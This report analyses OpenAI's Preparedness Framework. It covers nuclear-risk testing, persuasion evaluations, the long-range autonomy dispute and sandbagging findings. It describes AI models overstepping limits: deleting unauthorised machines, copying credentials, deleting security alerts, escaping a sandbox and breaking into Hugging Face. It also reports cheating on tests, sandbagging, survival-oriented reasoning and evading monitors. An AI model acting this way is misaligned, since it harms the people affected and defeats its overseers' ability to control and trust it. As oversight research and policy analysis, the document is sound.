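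OpenAI says it builds safeguards against requests for help with weapons and checks how well its models refuse them. But a refusal test does not measure how much a model could help someone who got around its refusals. OpenAI also promised to engage with US national security officials on how to assess nuclear and radiological risk. Anthropic had begun such work a year earlier.

### Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration

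In April 2024, Anthropic partnered with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude models, deliberately trying to get dangerous help from them. They worked in a secure environment, where they could use knowledge that Anthropic's own staff are not allowed to see.

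NNSA then drew up a list of signs that a conversation concerns weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with Anthropic. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones.

NNSA had to protect secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts. Anthropic took sample prompts from NNSA, generated hundreds more, ran them through the classifier, and sent the results to NNSA, which checked each label. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the number of invented prompts at more than 300.

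The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly, which Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported as 96% on 21 August, the day of the announcement.

Weapons prompts made up about 73% of the test. Every error was a missed weapons prompt, so the 3.8% of all prompts that the classifier got wrong were the same prompts as the 5.2% of weapons prompts it missed, and 3.8 divided by 5.2 is about 0.73. In real use, weapons prompts are a tiny fraction of conversations, so even a low rate of false alarms could produce many more false alarms than real detections. If the test had about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would have about a 45% chance of raising no false alarms on those 80.

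The classifier produced some false alarms when Anthropic started running it on a share of real conversations. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing current events. Another system, which reviews groups of flagged conversations together, correctly identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red teamers, who did not know it was running. These detections are better evidence that the classifier works than the results on invented examples, although Anthropic did not publish a detection rate for real use.

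The classifier is a safeguard that detects when a user wants help with a weapon. Its accuracy does not measure whether Claude could provide that help. The evidence about capability came from the year of red teaming, but Anthropic did not publish the detailed findings in its account. The partnership matters for OpenAI's measurability criterion because it shows that a private developer can have its models examined in a classified setting and receive something it can use afterwards. OpenAI was right that it could not fully study nuclear risk alone, but its criterion also lets it adopt tests from others.

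Full tracking requires testing before every release that the framework covers, but a government agency might take months to examine one model and might not have time for the next. An arrangement like Anthropic's could more easily support a yearly assessment than one before each release. That would be a reason to adapt the testing schedule for nuclear risk, or to keep the risk in the watch tier with a yearly review, which OpenAI has not promised. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier AI companies, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with NNSA.

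### How OpenAI measured persuasion

OpenAI had more direct evidence on persuasion than on nuclear risk, because it could test persuasion on ordinary people. OpenAI's 2024 *GPT-4o System Card* rates persuasion as borderline Medium and the other three risk categories as Low.

According to DT Next's *Latest AI model poses medium risk for political persuasion via text*, OpenAI set the thresholds for GPT-4o's persuasion rating before it saw the results. It measured how far the model's articles and chatbot conversations changed participants' political opinions, and compared the effect with that of articles by professional writers. The AI material was not more persuasive overall, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons, which was just enough for a Medium rating. OpenAI rated the voice version Low. Its audio clips had 78% of the effect of human recordings, and its spoken conversations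 had 65% of the effect of human ones.

OpenAI rated o3-mini Medium as well, but used different tests:

- ChangeMyView took its material from a forum on the website Reddit where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Human graders read a post and a reply, written by either a person or a model, and scored the reply from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness. OpenAI collected 3,000 scores. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all came between the 80th and 90th percentiles, so a randomly chosen reply from one of these models had an 80–90% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen human reply. OpenAI would have regarded a result well above the 95th percentile as clearly superhuman.
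- In a comparison of short political messages, people chose the more persuasive of two models' texts. o1 won 53.3% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and the latest GPT-4o beat o3-mini.
- MakeMePay was a simulated fraud in which one model tried to get money from another, GPT-4o, which believed that it had just received $100. Before safeguards, o3-mini obtained a payment in 79% of 1,000 conversations but only 9% of the available money, or roughly $11 per successful attempt.
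- MakeMeSay was a game in which a model tried to make GPT-4o say a secret word without noticing the attempt. Before safeguards, o3-mini succeeded 73% of the time.

Deep research received the same Medium rating in February 2025, with a similar ChangeMyView result. It obtained payments in 36% of MakeMePay conversations and won 24% of MakeMeSay games, fewer than GPT-4o. OpenAI added that deep research was too slow and expensive for a mass persuasion campaign, and that anyone planning one would probably also prefer a less wordy model.

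In some ways, the tests for o3-mini and deep research measured the feared harm less directly than the GPT-4o study did. ChangeMyView graders judged how persuasive an argument seemed, whereas the GPT-4o study measured whether people's opinions changed. The targets in MakeMePay and MakeMeSay were AI models, which may be easier or harder to manipulate than people. None of the tests could show whether a model had reached High, because writing a better reply than most forum users is very different from swaying a whole country.

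OpenAI acknowledged much of this in the deep research report. It wrote that real influence depends on how content is personalised, distributed and presented over time, and that the operations it had detected often involved repeated exposure or emotional reliance. It was therefore reconsidering how to assess persuasion. In its 2023 sample scorecard, OpenAI had already outlined a test closer to these conditions, which measured how long-term conversations with a digital "friend" affected political beliefs. Two months after the deep research report, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework.

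### Why persuasion did not join the watch tier

OpenAI said that its framework uses a specific definition of severe harm and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It also argued that many of these risks need society-wide solutions. Besides the Model Spec, usage limits and misuse investigations, it pointed to its role in C2PA, an industry group that sets standards for showing where digital content came from, and to its support for laws on the same subject in Florida and California. It said it would keep studying how models persuade people and how people form relationships with models, including the effect on users' emotional well-being.

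The severity argument is partly convincing, because persuasion rarely kills anyone directly and the economic damage from a manipulated election is hard to estimate. But the severity threshold was almost the same in 2023, when OpenAI defined catastrophic risk as hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severe harm or death for many people. It included persuasion under that definition and wrote that a Critical model would be a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states. OpenAI did not explain in 2025 why it no longer believed this.

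Persuasion also seems to meet at least one of the criteria. Propaganda is old, but AI could make the risk net new by making propaganda far cheaper to produce, which was OpenAI's original reason for concern. It is less clear whether the harm is instantaneous or irremediable, since opinions usually change slowly and can change back, although an election result normally stands. It is also doubtful whether the risk can be measured, for the reasons OpenAI gave in February.

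OpenAI had just described doubts about measuring persuasion, which would normally put a risk in the watch tier. But a Research Category must also have the potential to cause or contribute to severe harm. By leaving persuasion off the list, OpenAI implied either that persuasion lacked this potential or that other policies were a better place for it. Its explanation fits the second reading better but doesn't rule out the first. Google DeepMind, by contrast, later gave harmful manipulation its own capability threshold.

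Part of the persuasion category stayed in the framework. In 2023 OpenAI placed its tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) under persuasion. In 2025 it included social engineering in its definition of long-range autonomy and deception in its definition of undermining safeguards. The framework therefore still covers a model that manipulates an engineer to carry out a cyberattack, but no longer covers a person who uses a model to manipulate millions of voters.

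### Critics and a defender

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), an article in Fortune, collected reactions to the removal of persuasion. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, objected that persuasion could be existentially dangerous for particular people, including children, people who know little about AI and people living under authoritarian governments. This is mainly a criticism of OpenAI's severity threshold, because harm to individual children could be terrible without reaching the scale at which the framework applies.

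Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, called the downgrade a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a pattern of companies giving risks less priority just as their models approach them. OpenAI's published results give this only limited support. Its persuasion rating had risen from borderline Medium to Medium, but the ChangeMyView results for GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini were in the same range. The timing is still awkward, because under the 2023 rules a High rating would have blocked release until safeguards lowered the rating, and the 2025 change removed that potential block before any model had reached High.

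One safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who spoke anonymously, thought it reasonable for the company to deal with malicious persuasion through its terms of service. He said malicious persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release and is a vaguer, more ambivalent risk than chemical or biological weapons. Goldman and Kahn illustrated that ambivalence with a finding by researchers at Cornell and MIT that conversations with chatbots could lead people to question conspiracy theories. A high score on a persuasion test is not in itself a sign of danger, because the ability that helps a propagandist can also help someone correct a false belief.

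His argument about testing is a good reason not to block releases on the basis of a weak test, but it does little to justify ending work on better tests within the framework. OpenAI also enforces its terms of service only after release, so people may see an influence operation's material before the company finds and bans the operation. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe took no firm side. He read the change as a shift towards treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for OpenAI's ordinary usage rules, and said its effect on politics remained to be seen.

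### What OpenAI still owes on each risk

Under the framework, neither nuclear risk nor persuasion can now block a release by itself. They differ in the research and review OpenAI has promised for each.

| Duty under the framework | Both risks in 2023 | Nuclear and radiological since April 2025 | Persuasion since April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test capability before release | Yes | No | No |
| Hold back a model at a set level | Yes, above Medium after safeguards | No level set | No level set |
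| Develop threat models and tests | Yes | Yes | No, though OpenAI says it studies persuasion elsewhere |
| Send findings to the Safety Advisory Group | Yes, in a monthly report | Yes, after periodic reviews | No |
| Response to a dangerous finding | Reduce the risk before release | Potentially strengthen safeguards and consult the US government | None in the framework |

The nuclear entry also comes close to setting a threshold, because its wording about meaningful extra help with a radiological threat resembles the High threshold for biology. But OpenAI does not require a test for this entry, so it could release a model that fits the description without knowing that it does.

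OpenAI kept working on persuasion after removing it from the framework, and some of that work may be more useful than a laboratory test because investigators who find a real influence operation learn how people misuse the models. But OpenAI can change its usage rules or reassign its investigators without amending the framework, and no rule requires it to report their findings to the Safety Advisory Group as evidence about a catastrophic risk.

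Nuclear risk and persuasion both returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of 2026, its document on legal compliance, but their status in the Preparedness Framework did not change. If government scientists found that an OpenAI model could supply a missing step in building a nuclear bomb, the company would already have a listed risk, a suggested response and a group to receive the finding. Persuasion is no longer in that framework, so OpenAI would first have to decide whether it belonged there if researchers found that a model could swing a national election.

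## Long-range autonomy: a watched capability that decides whether other safeguards apply

Long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction, is one of OpenAI's Research Categories, but it also appears in the rules for cybersecurity, a Tracked Category. Since February 2026, OpenAI has said that one of the safeguards for models at High in cybersecurity applies only to those that also have long-range autonomy. A watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its framework by launching a model at High in cybersecurity without that safeguard.

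### Three passages that don't fit together

The disputed safeguard protects against misalignment. A safeguard against misuse stops a person from doing harm with a model, whereas a safeguard against misalignment stops the model from doing harm by itself, for instance by copying itself out of the company's systems or sabotaging its research. OpenAI needs this protection for its own use of a model as well as for its customers' use. Three passages of OpenAI's framework bear on when the company must have it:

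- The cybersecurity row of the table of Tracked Categories has a column for safeguards. For a model at High, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". It adds no other condition.
- The column beside it describes the risk. OpenAI writes that "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that could get past sandboxing (isolation from other systems) or monitoring might compromise the company's ability to track and reduce every other risk.
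- In the table of Research Categories, the potential response to long-range autonomy is to require a safeguards report on misalignment if a model is at High or Critical in any Tracked Category.

At High, OpenAI lists misalignment safeguards only for cybersecurity. For biology it lists security controls and safeguards against misuse, and for AI self-improvement only security controls. The research table therefore covers more models than the cybersecurity row, but it is unclear whether it covers all of them or only those with long-range autonomy. OpenAI also doesn't define "large-scale", so even the clearest of the three passages is somewhat ambiguous.

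### What each reading would require

The passages support at least four readings, which lead to different results for a model that is at the High level in cybersecurity and whose autonomy nobody has measured well.

| Reading | When the duty applies | Result if autonomy is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity row, unconditional | The model is at High in cybersecurity and OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale | OpenAI must have sufficient misalignment safeguards |
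| Cybersecurity row, conditional on autonomy | As above, and the model also has long-range autonomy | No duty until OpenAI concludes that the model has it |
| Research table, for every model | The model is at High or Critical in any Tracked Category | OpenAI must write a misalignment safeguards report |
| Research table, for autonomous models only | As above, and the model also has long-range autonomy | No duty until OpenAI concludes that the model has it |

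If the research table applied to every model, OpenAI would have had to produce a misalignment report well before 2026, because it had treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025. That makes it less likely that OpenAI intended the table to apply that broadly. The heading "potential response" also suggests that OpenAI would act on each entry only after finding the capability.

Under the unconditional reading of the cybersecurity row, OpenAI would have to identify the plausible ways in which the model could cause severe harm by itself, and support at least one of five claims about each. The claims are that the model lacks the autonomy to cause the harm, that its values are sound, that it reliably follows instructions that rule the harm out, that human and AI overseers would catch it, and that the system gives it no means of acting. OpenAI could therefore meet the requirement for a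 model with little autonomy without building anything new. It would still need evidence, and the framework's example is an evaluation showing that the model lacks long-range autonomy.

The two readings of the cybersecurity row thus differ mainly when the evidence is poor. On the unconditional reading, OpenAI has to show that the model lacks autonomy or protect against it in some other way, while on the conditional reading it has no duty until someone shows that the model is autonomous.

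The wording of the safeguards column favours the unconditional reading. OpenAI wrote other limits into that column, applying misuse safeguards to external deployment and misalignment safeguards to large-scale internal deployment, and it could have added autonomy as another. The list of five claims also supports this reading. If the requirement covered only models with long-range autonomy, OpenAI could never rely on the claim that a covered model lacks autonomy. However, OpenAI calls the examples in that appendix illustrative, so the argument from the list isn't conclusive.

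The conditional reading also has some support. The only misalignment danger in the cybersecurity row is an escape from OpenAI's controls, which OpenAI ties to long-range autonomy. Under the framework, OpenAI is also supposed to choose safeguards by first working out how the harm could plausibly happen in a given deployment. A model that can break into a server but loses track of its plan after an hour might have no plausible way to cause this harm.

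### What OpenAI reported about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the company's first launch to be treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), there was no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold. But it had passed the preset marks on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests, so OpenAI could not rule out High and applied the misuse safeguards as a precaution.

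OpenAI discussed misalignment in a separate section on internal deployment. It acknowledged that strong hacking skills could remove an obstacle for a model inclined to escape or sabotage research, and that such a model might succeed if it also had long-range autonomy. It wrote that it did not yet have evidence of either the inclination or the autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but that it also had no "robust evaluations and thresholding" for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. The only substitute it named was TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. OpenAI did not say what score would have indicated long-range autonomy.

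OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of its coding models for five months. The system covered all internal use of Codex through standard software, and OpenAI thought the results suggested a low propensity for misalignment. However, the system reviewed the model's behaviour only after the fact, so it could not prevent harm or stop a model from undermining other safeguards. OpenAI wrote that this monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. It therefore had part of a case for the model's safety but did not claim to have met the standard in the cybersecurity row.

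In a note at the end of the section, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had always meant the safeguards to apply when High cyber capability occurs together with long-range autonomy, and would make this clearer in future versions. OpenAI presented the note as a clarification rather than a change to the framework, which would have required SAG review.

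### The evidence for and against autonomy

The same card contains evidence about autonomy that OpenAI did not discuss in its section on misalignment. In Cyber Range, one of the card's three cybersecurity tests, a model must plan and complete an attack on a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at least once in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. In one scenario where it succeeded, it had to keep control of a machine over an unreliable connection, which took long coordination and repeated guesswork. OpenAI called this success a sign of stronger "long-horizon control" and thought the overall results suggested improved long-horizon autonomy.

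The model also found routes the testers had not planned. In one scenario it set off so many alarms that the test blocked it from finishing. It then found a key in a log file, used it to get into the alarm system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. After OpenAI fixed the flaw, the model kept trying similar methods without success.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GPT-5.3-Codex on harder cybersecurity work. It reported that the model was still making progress and finding new results after tens of hours and at least 50 million tokens. To work for that long, the model repeatedly summarised its work so far and continued from the summary.

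GPT-5.3-Codex did less well in tests by Irregular, an AI security company. It solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan an attack in several stages, choose between branches and recover when something goes wrong. In Irregular's other tests, it often gave up or asked for hints despite instructions not to, and the testers had to restart it. Cyber Range also has less distracting detail than a real network and no defenders who might interrupt the attack.

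OpenAI could reasonably have concluded from this that GPT-5.3-Codex probably lacked long-range autonomy, since the model could work for a long time but seemed unreliable at managing a complicated operation by itself. The claim that anyone had ruled the capability out is much harder to support. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, tested the model's ability to sabotage research and warned that the gains it found might reduce confidence in safety arguments that rest mainly on a model's inability to do harm.

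OpenAI handled uncertainty about cybersecurity and long-range autonomy in opposite ways. It could not rule out High capability in cybersecurity, so it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. It had no good test for long-range autonomy, but it treated the absence of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguard. One explanation is that OpenAI had set a passing mark for each of its cybersecurity tests, and the model had passed them all. OpenAI had set no such mark for TerminalBench, so no result on it could trigger a similar precaution for autonomy.

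### The Midas Project's complaint

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had launched the model without the misalignment safeguards its framework required. Nolan (2026) reported the dispute in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Fortune, 10 February). The allegation mattered legally because SB 53, a California law in force since January, requires large AI developers to follow their published frameworks.

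In its complaint, the group argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also argued that the company could not prove GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the potential violation especially embarrassing because the law lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it when necessary, as long as it is honest and follows the plan. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, had read the relevant documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

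OpenAI told Nolan it was confident that it had complied with the law. A spokesperson said GPT-5.3-Codex had completed the full testing and governance process and "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities". The company based this conclusion on the substitute tests and on the judgement of internal experts, including SAG.

The safeguards column is clear, so Calvin's objection is strong if it concerns that column alone. It is weaker for the framework as a whole, because the description of the risk mentions long-range autonomy. The argument from benchmarks also has a weakness, because a model can be the best in the world at autonomous tasks and still be unable to carry out a cyberattack without direction. No benchmark result could have settled the matter for either side, because OpenAI had never said what level of performance would count.

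SAG's involvement is somewhat reassuring, because it means people other than the model's developers considered the question. But SAG's members are leaders of the company, and OpenAI published no account of how they reached their view. Outsiders could check the cybersecurity rating against published results and explanations, but for the autonomy finding they had only the name of one benchmark.

It is unclear whether California investigated the matter. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny any investigation. A second Fortune article, Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, covered the dispute again in July and did not mention any action by the state, though an investigation could have been under way without being announced.

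### GPT-5.4 Thinking: an older model as evidence

OpenAI faced the same question a month later with GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity. In its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (5 March 2026), the company again wrote that it did not yet have evidence of long-range autonomy or of a tendency towards escape or sabotage. It cited TerminalBench and a new observation from monitoring internal use of "models of a similar capability profile", such as GPT-5.3-Codex, which had shown only a limited ability to stay coherent and hold on to a goal.

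Observations of real use are probably more informative than a benchmark, because they show whether a model keeps to its plan over a long and messy task. But these observations were of GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had released a month earlier, and GPT-5.4 Thinking did better on the most relevant outside test, CyScenarioBench. It solved 5 of the 11 challenges, while GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none. Irregular interpreted the result as greater operational ability in long scenarios. GPT-5.4 Thinking was still far from reliable, succeeding in only 11% of attempts on average. But the result undermined the assumption that the two models had similar autonomy, and OpenAI did not mention it in the section on misalignment.

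For misalignment safeguards, the company referred readers to the work it had described for GPT-5.3-Codex. It did not report developing a better test for long-range autonomy or setting a threshold.

### GPT-5.6: more evidence about behaviour

On 9 July OpenAI released three GPT-5.6 models, of which Sol is the most capable. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three as High in cybersecurity. In the earlier cards for GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking, a section on misalignment and internal deployment followed the account of security controls. The safeguards chapter in the GPT-5.6 card ends with the security controls.

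OpenAI did report more about how Sol might behave inside the company. It took records of coding work that its staff had done with GPT-5.5 and an unfinished version of Sol, cut each record off partway, and had both models continue from that point. Another AI system simulated the responses of files and tools. A monitor then rated the severity of any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan.

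Sol acted at level 3 more often than GPT-5.5, though OpenAI described the absolute rate as low and had never seen Sol act at level 4. In one case from real internal use, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers). Sol could not find them, so it chose three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work. In another case, Sol searched for stored login credentials and copied them to a different machine to keep a job running. OpenAI thought such behaviour came mostly from Sol being too eager to finish a task.

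This study measured how often Sol oversteps its instructions, which helps in judging the risk of using it internally. It did not measure how long or complex an operation Sol could complete without direction. This matters because a model that rarely oversteps but can work for days might be much more dangerous than one that oversteps often but cannot sustain a plan.

OpenAI reported that Sol and the smaller Terra could find vulnerabilities but had been unable to carry out a complete autonomous attack against a hardened target. In its more cautious threat model, the company said GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 had made significant gains in long-running work on finding and exploiting flaws, potentially at scale against poorly protected targets.

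METR (2026), an outside research organisation that tests AI models, also evaluated Sol. It estimated the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR found that Sol often cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, the estimate was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate exceeded 270 hours, far outside the range that its tasks can measure reliably.

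The time horizon shows that outsiders could measure an ability closely related to long-range autonomy. It doesn't measure long-range autonomy as OpenAI defines it, because a model might do well on long software tasks and still fail at a cyberattack. The result also depended heavily on how the testers treated cheating, which supports OpenAI's view that measurement is difficult. In August, OpenAI released new versions of Sol and Luna, the smallest model in the same family. It treated both as High in cybersecurity and used the same safeguards as in July.

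### The Hugging Face incident

Later in July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had broken out of a locked-down test environment. They had reached the internet through a previously unknown security flaw, then broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. According to Nolan, the models reportedly operated independently for days.

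Johnston argued that this settled the question of autonomy. He recalled that OpenAI had rejected the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex by saying the model lacked long-range autonomy. The model that attacked Hugging Face clearly had it, he said, "so where are the safeguards now?" Other critics were more concerned with whether the models had reached Critical in cybersecurity. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the attack did not meet the Critical threshold, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how that threshold worked.

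The incident closely fits OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy. The models carried out many steps over several days, no human directed them to attack the company, and the result was a real cyberattack, the example in the definition. The incident also matches the danger in the cybersecurity row, where OpenAI warned about a model that could get past its sandbox. Earlier that month, OpenAI had reported that Sol could not complete an autonomous attack on a hardened target in its tests.

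The evidence is not quite conclusive. Two models took part, and the unreleased one may have done the steps that Sol could not. Hugging Face may have been less well protected than the targets in OpenAI's tests. Humans had also given the models a cybersecurity problem to solve, though they had not suggested this method. These doubts apply to what Sol could do alone, and much less to the unreleased model or to whether OpenAI was by then using systems internally that could carry out a long attack without direction.

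The incident is weak evidence about whether OpenAI was right in February, because GPT-5.3-Codex was an older and weaker model. It counts more against OpenAI's position in July. Even if only models with long-range autonomy need misalignment safeguards, at least one model inside the company had probably met that condition. OpenAI's substitute tests had not led it to announce this before the attack.

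OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the Critical threshold. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and said the company was reviewing it with outside advisers, under the oversight of the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI promised to publish a technical report after the review.

### What OpenAI required for Astra

By September OpenAI's position had changed. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the framework required safeguards even for internal deployment, "given Astra's cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously". That fits the reading OpenAI gave in February, since it names both capabilities. OpenAI cites no test or score for Astra's autonomy in that section.

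The company described two rounds of changes. After the Hugging Face incident, it introduced strict controls on training and evaluations to deal with weaknesses that the attack had revealed. Soon afterwards it concluded that Astra might reach Critical in cybersecurity, and strengthened its protections again. Some of the resulting safeguards correct faults that OpenAI had acknowledged in February:

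- Monitoring for misalignment covers all work in which Astra uses tools. It alerts staff, who can stop the work, whereas the monitoring of GPT-5.3-Codex reviewed behaviour only after the fact.
- A new Astra model must pass an alignment evaluation before internal use. OpenAI then restricts access to it for an initial period before making it more widely available to staff as a coding agent.
- OpenAI paused work that did not comply until staff had brought it up to standard.

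OpenAI also added misalignment monitoring to the tool use of outside customers, at what it called a significant computing cost.

These safeguards are substantial, but there is reason for caution about how well they work. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. But when OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage and avoid detection, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the monitors read.

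Astra is an imperfect test of whether long-range autonomy now triggers safeguards, because it was at Critical in cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI would have had to protect its internal systems even if it had judged that Astra could not work alone. A model at High with clear long-range autonomy would be a better test, and Sol may already have been one.

### A condition without a threshold

OpenAI's interpretation rests on a reasonable idea. A model needs more than hacking skill to escape a company's control, and a safeguard that slows research and uses a lot of computing power should apply where the danger is real. OpenAI was also candid about the weakness of its tests and monitoring, and The Midas Project drew on those admissions in its complaint.

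OpenAI made a binding safeguard depend on a watch-tier capability for which it has no threshold and no duty to test. Under the conditional reading, it can therefore leave the safeguard off without breaking any rule about testing, because it has not finished developing a test.

This also gives OpenAI little incentive to close the gap, because a good test could only add to its obligations by showing that a model needs expensive safeguards. There is no evidence that OpenAI delayed the work for this reason, and in February it listed better measurement of long-range autonomy among the tasks it was speeding up. But outsiders had no date by which to expect a result, and by July the best evidence about this capability came from an attack on another company.

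OpenAI could have set a provisional threshold. It wrote that passing all three of its cybersecurity tests was necessary but not sufficient for High, and still used them to decide when to take precautions. It could have used CyScenarioBench or METR's time horizon in the same way, for example by applying misalignment safeguards to any model whose time horizon might exceed 20 hours. METR's interval for Sol ran from 5 to 40 hours, so it would not have shown whether Sol exceeded 20. Under the rule that OpenAI followed for GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity, failure to rule that out would have been enough to apply the safeguards.

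OpenAI could also have dropped the long-range autonomy condition. It moved in this direction with its August monitoring requirement, which depends on whether a model is at least as capable as Sol, so nobody has to decide first whether the model has long-range autonomy. The comparison with Sol is rough, but staff can make it before a model does any damage.

The framework does not yet include either change or the promised clarification, so only a note in one model's system card explicitly links High cyber capability to long-range autonomy. Rewriting the cybersecurity row to match that note would end the argument about wording, but OpenAI would still need to explain how it decides that a model has long-range autonomy and what it will do when it can't tell.

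## What OpenAI has published on its other Research Categories

Most of what OpenAI has published on its Research Categories is in its system cards. Some cards have a section headed "Research Category Update", in which OpenAI summarises findings on one of these categories. These sections are the best public evidence of whether listing sandbagging, undermining safeguards, and autonomous replication and adaptation as Research Categories has led to research on them.

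### Which system cards have an update

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card of August 2025 had an update on sandbagging, with findings by Apollo Research. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) included another short update in November, also based on Apollo's tests. The *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), which covered GPT-5.2-Codex in December, had no sandbagging update. The table shows the November and December cards and four later ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models.

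| Model and date of card | Category of update | Evaluator | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Sandbagging | Apollo | Deception broadly similar to GPT-5, with more sandbagging on some tasks |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025 | None | None | None |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Sandbagging | Apollo | Strong ability to sabotage; occasional sandbagging |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | Sandbagging | Apollo | Accuracy 6 points lower when the model had a reason to do badly |
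| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Sandbagging | Apollo | No sandbagging, but the model often recognised the test |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Sandbagging | Apollo | No drop in accuracy when the model had a reason to do badly |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Undermining safeguards | AISI | No confirmed unprompted sabotage; some cheating and misleading messages |

Across these six cards, OpenAI gave five updates on sandbagging, one on undermining safeguards, and none on long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, or nuclear and radiological risk. It did discuss long-range autonomy in some of the cards, but under the heading of internal deployment. In the GPT-5.5 card, for example, it again reported no evidence of the capability, relying on TerminalBench and on weaknesses it had seen when its staff used the model.

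Every update in the table is based on testing by Apollo or AISI. Outside evaluators have less reason than OpenAI to want a reassuring result, but OpenAI writes the summaries, which vary in detail. The summary for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gave no rates for the behaviour Apollo had found.

OpenAI also reports relevant research elsewhere in the cards. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI ran 13 evaluations of whether a monitor could detect problems by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The model did worse overall than GPT-5 Thinking, although OpenAI attributed part of the decline to how the tests counted false alarms. This research helps show whether a model could undermine its safeguards, so counting only the official updates understates how much OpenAI has published on that category.

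### What Apollo found about sandbagging

To detect sandbagging, a tester needs to know how well the model can do when it tries. Apollo compares the model's accuracy on capability questions under two conditions, one of which gives it a reason to do badly. If accuracy is lower in that condition, the model is probably underperforming on purpose.

OpenAI and Apollo had already worked together on the broader problem of covert behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published in September 2025, they trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to reason about written rules against covert action before acting. The rate of covert actions by o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also recognised tests more often, and the researchers found evidence that this recognition reduced covert action, so it may explain part of the improvement.

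In the November 2025 update, Apollo found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was about as deceptive as GPT-5 overall, but on some tasks it more often deliberately underperformed or falsely claimed to have finished. Apollo thought the model was probably not capable of causing catastrophic harm through scheming (pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate).

The results for GPT-5.3-Codex were more troubling. According to OpenAI, the model sometimes sandbagged on questions about subjects like biology and chemistry, even when Apollo had given it no explicit goal that sandbagging would serve. In some cases it reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Overall, it took covert actions at a low rate, similar to GPT-5 and GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI did not publish how often the model sandbagged, so readers can't tell whether it did so often enough to distort a capability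 score.

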